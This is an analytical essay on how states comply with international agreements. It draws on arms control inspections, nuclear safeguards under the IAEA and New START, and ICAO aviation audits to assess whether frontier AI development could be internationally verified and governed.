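Scholars have long disputed how well states keep their promises. According to Simmons, even some who doubt that law restrains powerful states, such as Hans Morgenthau, have accepted that compliance is fairly widespread. But Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, argued that nobody can measure the overall level of compliance, and that both the view that states generally comply and the view that they cheat whenever it pays are starting assumptions. They preferred the first, reasoning that governments would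 hardly spend so much effort drafting and negotiating treaties if they did not expect to be bound.

On this view, most violations have innocent causes, such as an ambiguous text, a government without the money or staff to comply, or an economic shock. Punishment is therefore the wrong remedy, and governments should instead settle disputes by discussion, help one another to comply and make their conduct more transparent. Other scholars built on these ideas, and critics called this group the managerial school.

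Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is generally good but deny that it proves much. They imagine a school board member who compares concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, with concerts in a district that has made no cuts. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that her own orchestras now play easier pieces. Governments also choose what they commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

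Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if each side would answer a violation with two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts make cheating more profitable, so they need longer retaliation. Even if retaliation lasted forever, the countries could sustain a cut of at most about 37 percent.

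Their criticism is logically convincing. A record of good compliance with easy promises cannot show whether states would keep hard ones without enforcement. The US–Soviet arms agreements offer some evidence for Downs and colleagues. As Dai notes, they found that the expectation of punishment helped both sides comply with some of these agreements, although the treaties had no formal enforcement clauses. Fearon, however, doubts that weak enforcement kept the agreements shallow. If it had, he argues, American and Soviet leaders should have been unhappy about the benefits they were missing and looked hard for better ways to enforce a deal. But in the 1950s, Dulles was more interested in winning the contest for public opinion.

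### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Averell Harriman, an American envoy, once assured the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that the United States would not use arms inspections for spying. Khrushchev compared the inspectors to a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese: "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." The theory in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) centres on this risk that inspections will be used for spying.

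In their model, one state may arm in secret, and the other may respond with force or an arms build-up of its own. A deal needs enough monitoring to make cheating likely to fail. But monitoring can also reveal weaknesses, and if it reveals too many, the other state gains more by exploiting them than by keeping the deal. No deal is possible when catching a cheat would take more openness than the inspected state can safely allow.

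Coe and Vaynman show that two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspection revealed only whether they were complying. The worked example gives the same result: with instant discovery, k is zero and d^k equals 1, which is always above the threshold. This is a good reply to Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), which argues that rivals with opposing aims cannot reach meaningful agreements. Even a hostile government gains nothing by cheating if the other side will catch it at once. But monitoring is seldom that effective without also revealing information that could harm the inspected state.

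Coe and Vaynman test the theory in three settings. In the first, Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that handled his security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and this mistake contributed to the 2003 invasion.

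Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Limits on air forces would have needed inspectors, because a factory for civilian aircraft could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

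The third setting is the Cold War, where most agreements covered weapons that each side could count by satellite, but the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required inspections. American negotiators first demanded access at any time and place, then realised they could not accept such visits themselves. They settled for narrower access. For one factory, they devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

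These three arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented. If American leaders in the 1950s wanted to race anyway, as Evangelista thought, safe inspections would have changed little. The Iraqi case is more persuasive because Iraq kept inspectors out of important sites even though it had no banned weapons left to protect.

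### When civilian and military uses look alike

Some technologies are much harder to inspect safely than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that inspectors must look more closely when outsiders can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and that they might see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used across the armed forces and the economy.

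| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: no agreements |

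Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". They classified 24 weapon technologies, which became 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time. By their own scoring, 23 cases strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. The moderate case is biotechnology since 1953. States banned biological weapons, but the treaty has no system for checking compliance.

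Space technology moved from the category that is easiest to limit by agreement to the one that is hardest. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell what most Soviet ones were for. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could find no acceptable way to prove that it was harmless.

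A change within one technology is better evidence than the overall score, because the same two rivals were bargaining throughout. But their relations also worsened after 1979, so it is hard to isolate the technology's effect. Vaynman and Volpe also score their theory generously. Among technologies that have few uses but whose military uses are hard to recognise, they count both the inspected nuclear treaty and the failed missile talks of the 1960s as strong support. They also count the lack of any agreement limiting motor vehicles as support, although governments may never have had much reason to want one.

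### Predictions for AI

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. The signs that a system is military would be hidden in its code, and AI will be part of so many weapons and products that inspecting it could expose far more than the agreement covers. They recommend limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess, because outsiders can often observe the effects of an action. But states could then respond only after the damage was done, and some rules on conduct would still be hard to check. Nobody could tell from the ruins of a building whether a human had approved the strike, so the American and Chinese understanding on military decisions could not be verified even if it were in writing.

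Their prediction concerns military uses, but a rule on frontier training need not distinguish those from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, which would have removed the need to tell military from civilian ones but left the civilian economy without lorries. Likewise, a cap on every training run above a certain size would be easier to check than a ban on military AI, but more expensive. That expense matters to a president who has ruled out rules that destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

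Checks would also have to be fast. Epoch AI puts the average gap between American and Chinese models at seven months, so a yearly report could arrive after a cheating state had closed the gap or doubled it. Trump's view that the race has no prize for second place corresponds to the higher cheating payoff in the worked example, which means cheating must be detected sooner. The warning in *Qiushi* that AI could threaten human survival makes the race look worse, which allows more time for detection. If both governments came to share that fear, they could accept slower and less intrusive checks than they would need today.

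Even with better monitoring, governments would still have to agree on terms. A lasting cap could fix the ranking for years, so Fearon's argument implies that China would hold out for room to catch up and the United States for terms that preserved its lead. American officials who expect export controls to weaken China have the same reason to wait that Dulles had. Fearon also notes that the risk of being left out of a deal makes governments settle sooner, but that risk puts little pressure on a government whose participation is essential. Britain and France might hurry to join a cap on frontier training, whereas the United States and China could both stall without being left out.

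Until a cap looks enforceable, governments will most likely agree only to vague texts and easy promises. The September agreement on an incident channel fits that description, though it could still be a first step, since governments sometimes sign a loose framework to organise later talks. Compliance with such agreements will probably be excellent, but Downs and colleagues would give it little weight. The understanding on military decisions, which by Bessent's account did not touch competition, comes close to their definition of a shallow promise. A company delaying or shrinking a training run because of an international rule would be stronger evidence than compliance with agreements like these.

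*What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) offers a different reading of the Cold War, arguing that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. If the United States and China have the same motive now, they will agree most readily on keeping dangerous AI away from everyone else. Bessent's planned protocols on weapons and non-state groups fit this pattern. Extending such cooperation to other countries' AI programmes would require little of the two governments, but it would give those countries the grievance that India had against the nuclear treaty.

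## What did the nuclear powers accept?

Advocates of international control of AI often cite nuclear technology as a precedent. The leading nuclear states accepted inspections by an international agency at civilian sites of their own choosing, and the United States and the Soviet Union also let each other's inspectors onto their missile bases. No leading state has put its weapons under an international body, although the United States formally offered to in 1946.

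### The Baruch Plan

For four years after August 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. In March 1946 a group of experts, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, gave the State Department a plan for the country to give up this monopoly. They assumed that inspectors alone could not stop governments from using civilian plants to make bombs, so they proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and production plants (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The authority would spread its plants across many countries so that no state would gain a great advantage if the system collapsed.

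President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, and Baruch insisted on changes. His speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, set out four main elements:

1. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could threaten world security, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. It would license and inspect all other nuclear work.
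2. Its staff would have free access to member countries. Baruch argued that ownership would make inspection easier, because if only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, the mere existence of any other would prove a violation.
3. The treaty would fix penalties in advance, and no country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect a violator. Baruch warned that a state which seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months.
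4. The system would come into effect in stages, with a survey of the world's uranium and thorium among the first tasks. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when adequate controls were working.

Baruch also told the delegates that their peoples were tired of "mouthings about narrow sovereignty". An American official seems unlikely to say this about AI in 2026.

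### Why Moscow refused

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to make its main concession first.

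The Soviet Union had good reasons to dislike the order of steps in the American plan. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that its only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch's plan would have made it reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. A survey of mines and plants could also have identified targets for bombers, and over the next few years several American generals and writers called for an attack on the Soviet programme. Soviet officials also did not expect the international authority to be neutral, since the United States and its allies had a majority at the UN.

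Better terms might have made no difference. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told one of Baruch's aides in October 1946 that his government wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside", which is a clear claim to Vattelian sovereignty.

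A few weeks later Stalin nevertheless approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that he did so after Americans criticized the Soviet position for leaving out international control. The bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

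American support for the plan was also thin, partly because many officials expected the monopoly to last. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart in 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Governments that feel sure of their lead see little reason to give it up in negotiations. Groves's mistake is a reason for caution about relying on Trump's estimate that the United States is a year or more ahead in AI.

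In the final vote, at the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members supported Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union then used its veto in the Security Council to block the plan. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that haggling continued until the Soviet nuclear test ended the chance of agreement. Some token debate continued into 1948, but according to the Department of Energy the plan was dead by early 1947.

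Zaidi and Dafoe think clearer policymaking would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Their argument is convincing, although they had much better evidence about Washington than about Moscow. Baruch insisted on the veto clause, the part of his plan that most offended Soviet sovereignty, although it added almost nothing to anyone's security. As Wallace and other critics noted, if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided.

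The campaign group ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* treats the episode as proof that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be in humanity's interest. It describes the sacrifice as largely symbolic, but in 1946 it was more than that, because the plan asked the Soviet Union to reveal its most closely guarded sites to a rival that could already destroy them.

### An agency that serves its members

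When President Eisenhower proposed a new international agency in December 1953, the Soviet Union and Britain also had bombs, and the United States could not regain the monopoly that Baruch had offered to trade. Eisenhower wanted governments to share nuclear technology for peaceful uses. All eighty-two states at the conference on the agency's founding treaty supported the final text. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) called this result "truly remarkable". Seventy states signed the treaty on 26 October 1956, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened the next year.

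The IAEA was easy to support because it required so little. Under its Statute, it promotes nuclear energy and can supply materials and equipment to members that ask for help. It applies safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check for military use, to whatever it supplies, but it can inspect other activities only if the states concerned request it. The agency must observe "the sovereign rights of States", and it reports serious problems to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies. The Statute also reserves seats on the agency's governing board for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, so those states always help to supervise the inspectors.

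France accepted more from its neighbours. In 1957 it joined Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany in founding Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. The Euratom Treaty makes the community the legal owner of its members' enriched uranium and plutonium, and lets European Commission inspectors enter civilian sites at any time. On paper, this resembles Baruch's first element. But companies and governments keep an unlimited right to use the material they hold, and the inspectors have no authority over material meant for defence. France tested its first bomb in February 1960 without leaving the community. The EU's AI Act separates civilian from military work similarly.

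### Two classes of state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the IAEA most of its present work. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire such weapons and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, the weapon states promise to share civilian technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Inspectors check whether the other members keep their promise, but nobody checks whether the weapon states are negotiating in good faith. France and China did not join until 1992.

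Safeguards work like an audit. A government keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, reports them to the IAEA and tells the agency how each plant is designed. Inspectors then visit to make their own measurements, take samples and compare the results with the accounts. The agency uses seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, the aim is to detect in time any diversion of a "significant quantity", and to deter it through the risk of early detection. For plutonium, the agency sets that quantity at eight kilograms, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses.

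The IAEA reported that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025. Most of them have no nuclear weapons and have accepted foreign inspectors as a normal part of running a nuclear industry. Their acceptance is weak evidence of what a leading state would accept.

### Sites the weapon states chose to open

The leading states opened some of their own sites because their allies complained. In 1967 Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected that inspectors could disrupt their companies' production and learn trade secrets, while American and British competitors would face no inspections. The dispute became a serious obstacle to the treaty, according to a State Department history in the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*.

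On 2 December 1967 President Johnson announced that the United States would let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later, and both offers helped win over the industrial countries. The other three weapon states later made their own arrangements. These are called voluntary offer agreements because the treaty does not require weapon states to accept any safeguards.

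The US agreement took effect in December 1980, after the Senate approved it unanimously. The US government alone decides which sites to list for inspection, and the IAEA chooses which of those to inspect. The government can remove a site that becomes associated with national security work, and it can move nuclear material from a listed site to one closed to inspectors. The inspections show other countries that American companies carry a similar burden. They do not check whether the United States is making bombs, since it may lawfully do so.

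Even this was more than the IAEA could afford. Its members calculated that the United States and Britain had as many eligible sites as all the non-weapon states together, so inspecting them all would have doubled the safeguards budget. Australia suggested concentrating on sites with advanced designs or strong foreign competitors. The first American list contained more than 200 sites, of which the IAEA initially picked two power reactors and a fuel factory for full inspection. In 2022 it applied safeguards at only one American site (a storage facility), two sites in China, three in France, three in Britain and one in Russia, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a website run by the Hiroshima prefectural government.

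Although the numbers were small, the voluntary offers included some sensitive places. Between 1983 and 1985, inspectors made unannounced visits to the centrifuge rooms at an American enrichment plant, where the design of the machines was a valuable secret. The agreement also lets the United States show inspectors especially sensitive designs on its own premises instead of sending the designs to the IAEA in Vienna. The US government has therefore already accepted international inspectors inside a plant with secret, commercially valuable technology, on terms that it largely controlled.

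### Iraq's hidden programme and North Korea's exit

Safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty originally checked whether a government's declarations were true, and were poorly suited to finding what it had left out. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while a member of the treaty. To address this weakness, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997 that each country could add to its safeguards agreement.

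A country that accepts the protocol must also declare its nuclear research, uranium mines, equipment factories and relevant trade. Inspectors can then visit at short notice to check that the declarations are complete. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had also brought a protocol into force. The IAEA took forty years from its founding to gain this power to look for undeclared work, and a similar delay would make an AI inspectorate useless. The IAEA also still needs each country's consent.

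The United States adopted the full text of the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol in 2009, but added a clause that excludes access to activities, places or information of direct national security significance. It kept this exemption even after the Iraqi case had shown how much a government could hide. It may also use "managed access" to limit what inspectors see during a visit, and officials accompany the inspectors to protect secrets, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. Congress called American participation "completely voluntary" in law (*22 USC 8101*, OpenJurist).

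North Korea exposed a different weakness, which is that members can withdraw. It joined the treaty in 1985, quarrelled with inspectors over its plutonium, and announced in March 1993 that it would leave. The treaty requires three months' notice, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the period ended. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. It tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA no longer applies safeguards there and can only stay ready to return "if and when requested", according to its *Safeguards in 2025*.

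Diplomats call this kind of exit "breakout", which means leaving or breaking an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. Three months' notice would be especially dangerous in an AI treaty because a company could prepare a large training run while its government was still a member and start it as soon as the notice expired.

### Inspections between rivals

The superpowers accepted the most intrusive inspections from each other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, they destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side posted inspectors permanently outside one of the other side's missile factories. The START treaty of 1991, which limited longer-range weapons, added more visits to bases and factories.

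New START, signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. It was the first treaty that let inspectors directly count the warheads on a missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Inspectors could arrive at short notice and have the host open a missile. The host could cover the warheads, so inspectors saw how many there were but not how they were made.

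Each government gave its rival access that it had never given the IAEA, because it received the same access in return. This reciprocity also made the inspections fragile. Both sides stopped them in 2020 because of Covid-19. The United States tried to restart them in 2022, but Russia refused, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine, The Republic reported. Russia still promised to respect the limits on warheads and missiles. Without inspections, the United States had to rely on its own intelligence, and judged only that Russia "may" have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

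In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026).

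Reports conflict on what happened next. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. Russia said publicly in February that it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. But when the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were having no dialogue on the subject. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí hạt nhân* reports that in October a Kremlin spokesman called the lack of a treaty "extremely dangerous". France had announced in March that it would stop publishing the size of its arsenal.

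Trump wants China to join the next nuclear arms treaty. Chinese officials say it is too early because China's arsenal is much smaller, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026).

### What the leading states got in return

| Arrangement | What leading states accepted | What they kept out of reach | What they received |
|---|---|---|---|
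| Euratom | France: European inspectors at civilian sites | Material for defence | A common nuclear market and shared research |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Duties to share civilian technology and to negotiate on disarmament | Their weapons | Other states' promise to stay without weapons, with inspections |
| Voluntary offers and the US Additional Protocol | IAEA inspectors at some civilian sites | Anything with national security significance | Wider acceptance of inspections by other industrial countries |
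| INF, START and New START | A rival's inspectors at missile bases or factories | Warhead designs | The same access to the rival's sites |

Many states without nuclear weapons wanted reactors, fuel and training in return for their consent. West Germany and Japan also relied on American promises to defend them, which made a bomb of their own less necessary. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect its borders. Russia's invasions in 2014 and 2022 have made it much harder to persuade states to accept such pledges.

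The leading AI countries could offer chips, models and computing time to countries that accept rules, as the nuclear powers did with reactors. They now supply much of this without asking for any safety commitment, and they compete with each other for customers, which weakens any condition either might set.

### An IAEA for AI?

Belfield imagines the proposed AI counterpart to the IAEA growing in five phases. National institutes would first test new frontier models, then share data and methods through an international network. Governments would turn the best methods into common standards at the AI summits. The agency would then monitor compliance, starting with whether companies had published what they promised. It would try out inspections of data centres only in the last phase. The IAEA developed gradually too. Its early safeguards covered only research and small power reactors, and it did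 not agree its model for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s.

By December 2026 the first two phases had partly happened, since Britain and the United States had tested models together. The third had stalled because the summits had moved away from binding safety standards and the Trump administration opposed new oversight bodies. Belfield also expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China. That might help to harmonise the allies' rules, but the United States and China could not use the agency to find out what each other's developers were doing.

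Critics have objected that governments disagree about AI's dangers, that software is intangible and that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield answers the second objection best. A trained model may be only a file, but training one at the frontier takes huge data centres and chips, and many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each item that nuclear exporters control has six to 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could therefore find the equipment. Belfield is also right that the IAEA has succeeded in much of its work, but it succeeded mainly at inspecting states that had promised not to have nuclear weapons. An AI agency that inspected American and Chinese developers would be inspecting the leading states in AI, whereas the IAEA has inspected the leading nuclear states only at sites they offered.

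Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more cautious. Nuclear and AI treaties would both have to restrict companies as well as governments, protect secrets, catch well-funded cheats and track items with civilian and military uses across a whole country. Baker expects governments to accept only less burdensome checks for AI, because they treat its security risks as a lower priority, though this could change as the risks become more pressing. The essay in *Qiushi* and the talks between Bessent and He suggest that this priority has begun to change, but neither government has yet accepted any inspections.

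It is harder to decide what AI inspectors would measure. Nuclear inspectors weigh plutonium and count warheads, and experts from hostile countries can agree on the result. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable test can show in advance whether a model will cause harm. Researchers are studying how models work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. An agency could count chips as the IAEA counts nuclear material, but this would show only the scale of a training run, not how dangerous the resulting model was.

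Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences. Governments controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies lead in AI and already earn money from it. The world had seen two cities destroyed before Baruch spoke, whereas people can still dismiss the worst AI accidents as fantasy. Some of their contrasts are weaker now than they were in 2021. They described AI research as relatively open, but leading American companies now keep their training methods secret. They also thought the interests of today's great powers were less directly opposed than those of the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946, which is harder to believe after Trump's remarks about winning the race.

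The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that a country gains little from more warheads once it can destroy its attacker even after a surprise attack. Washington and Moscow could therefore accept equal limits without feeling exposed. Nobody has identified a similar point beyond which better AI brings little gain. A government that expects each new model to bring a further military or economic advantage will find any cap much harder to accept than New START's limit of 1,550 warheads.

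The national security exemption would also work differently for AI. A nuclear power can open a commercial reactor to inspectors and keep a bomb factory closed, because they are separate buildings. A frontier AI company may train one model in one data centre and sell it to both banks and the armed forces. If the United States copied its nuclear exemption into an AI agreement, it could plausibly withhold every important site. A voluntary offer on those terms might still reassure French or Korean companies that their American competitors faced the same rules. China would gain little without access to the withheld sites, and the United States has opened its most sensitive nuclear sites only to a rival that opened its own.

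## Why do states follow international aviation rules?

The nuclear powers let international inspectors see only the sites they chose to open. The same governments have accepted more oversight in civil aviation. Common safety rules cover how private companies build, maintain and fly aircraft, and an international agency audits the national regulators that apply those rules, including the American and Chinese ones. Yet Article 1 of the treaty behind this system, the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), recognises every state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory".

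That sovereignty also gives the rules their force. A government that controls its airspace can turn away foreign aircraft it does not trust, so an airline that wants to fly abroad needs a home regulator that other governments trust.

### What the Chicago Convention requires

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system for AI. According to the paper, 52 governments negotiated the aviation treaty in Chicago in about a month. The treaty created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that now has 193 member states. ICAO's Council, made up of 36 states elected by the members, adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote. A new standard normally takes effect within three months unless a majority of all members object. A government can therefore be subject to a standard it voted against.

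A state does not have to comply with ICAO's standards. Under Article 38, a government that finds a standard impracticable, or considers a different rule necessary, must notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO then tells all the other members. Panama signed the convention with a reservation that the standards were only recommendations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, calls the standards "presumptively binding", while ICAO calls implementing them a "sovereign regulatory responsibility" of each state.

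A government can easily opt out of ICAO standards legally, but doing so can be expensive because its airlines may lose their foreign services. Article 33 obliges each member to recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences that other members issue, provided the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. Members need not recognise those issued under weaker requirements. Under Articles 39 and 40, an aircraft's certificate must list any airworthiness standard the aircraft fails to meet, and the aircraft may then fly abroad only with the permission of each country it enters. Under Article 6, scheduled airlines need permission for every international route, whether or not their aircraft meet the standards.

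Over the high seas, where no state has sovereignty, Article 12 applies the rules of the air made under the convention, and governments have no right to differ from them. Article 3 excludes "state aircraft", meaning those used in military, customs and police services, from the convention. These aircraft may not enter another country's airspace without its permission, but when governments regulate their own state aircraft, they promise only to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft.

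Many of the rules, such as those on standard signals, solve coordination problems and hardly need enforcing. But someone has to check whether governments are hiring too few inspectors or ignoring poor maintenance, because doing so can save them money and their airlines will still want to fly to London and New York.

### Who checks, and who can refuse entry

ICAO is not a global regulator, as Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021) points out. It cannot close a country's airspace, shut down a route or condemn an airline for poor safety. The convention does include some penalties. If a member brings a formal dispute and the Council makes a final ruling that an airline is breaking the convention, all members must bar that airline from their airspace. The Assembly, in which every member has a vote, must suspend the voting rights of a state that defaults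 in such a dispute. National governments and the EU handle routine enforcement, using ICAO's standards to decide whom to let in.

| Check | Who runs it | What it judges | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme, compulsory since 1999 | ICAO | A country's regulators | Other governments learn of the weaknesses, and ICAO may help to fix them |
| International Aviation Safety Assessment, since 1992 | The FAA | A country's regulators | The country's airlines may not add services to the United States |
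| EU Air Safety List, since 2006 | The European Commission, with national experts | Single airlines, or all those a country certifies | The airlines may not fly to, from or over the EU |

A foreign airliner's crash in New York in 1990 led to the American programme. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, it assesses whether a country can apply ICAO's standards, not the record of individual airlines. Countries that pass are rated Category 1 and those that fail Category 2. Costa Rica, rated Category 1 since 1996, fell to Category 2 in 2019. Its airlines could keep their existing American services but could not start new ones, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. Mexico, a far larger aviation market, fell to Category 2 in 2021 (OPSGROUP, *The Mexican Downgrade*, 2021) and did not regain Category 1 until September 2023.

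Other large markets use the same standards. Trager and colleagues note that Chinese law recognises foreign crew licences and airworthiness certificates only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum. After its June 2026 update, the EU list banned 154 airlines, 126 of them because regulators in 16 countries did not supervise them adequately, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). Listing also puts off passengers. In a survey the Commission published with the update, only 8 percent of Europeans said they would still book a flight on a listed airline.

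This pressure can take twenty years to work, as it did in Kyrgyzstan. The EU banned all Kyrgyz airlines when the list began in 2006. ICAO audited the country in 2016, and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States then went there to train its officials. More recently, the Kyrgyz regulator suspended the operating certificates of five of the country's twelve airlines as part of its effort to get off the list, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026). The EU lifted the ban in June 2026. The suspensions are strong evidence that market access matters, but Kyrgyzstan also needed a lot of outside help to build a regulator that worked.

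Governments also use control of their airspace for purposes other than safety. *Coercive Diplomacy in the Skies* (2022) describes governments that cite national security when they keep out particular countries' aircraft to put political pressure on those countries. Such restrictions arguably violate the convention, which requires a country that closes part of its airspace to treat foreign airlines the same as its own. AI exporters would probably suspect that any ban on their products had the same motive.

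### From voluntary audits to compulsory ones

For more than fifty years, ICAO could not audit its members without their consent. It first offered voluntary audits. By 1998 about 85 states had asked for one and ICAO had completed 70, Warwick reported in the trade magazine FlightGlobal. That October the Assembly made audits compulsory from 1 January 1999. Members agreed that the results should be used only for safety, because they feared that competitors would exploit them commercially. Every state had to sign the same memorandum with ICAO, without changes, according to *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*.

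Six major fatal accidents in August and September 2005 reminded officials that weaknesses found by the auditors remained. In March 2006, aviation chiefs from 153 states agreed to post audit results on ICAO's public website (Flight Safety Foundation, 2006).

Auditors work through a standard list of questions in eight areas, from legislation to accident investigation. They ask, for example, whether a regulator has enough qualified inspectors and whether it follows up on the problems those inspectors find. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* puts the average score at 68.67 percent for 2022 to 2024, while an ICAO working paper on the same period gives 67.71 percent. Omobola (2026) reports that the average had reached 70.4 percent by spring 2026 and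 that Nigeria had raised its score from 70 to 91 percent.

Governments follow aviation rules less closely than the system's reputation suggests. The average state fails almost a third of the audit questions, and the weakest area is accident investigation, with an average score of 56 percent. At the end of 2024, six states had nine unresolved "significant safety concerns", the most serious kind of finding. Audits are compulsory but still depend on states' cooperation. *USOAP Insight* (2026), the newsletter of ICAO's audit programme, reports that in 2025 ICAO carried out 20 audits and related checks while states postponed seven, and that it recorded 2,862 new findings but closed only 985.

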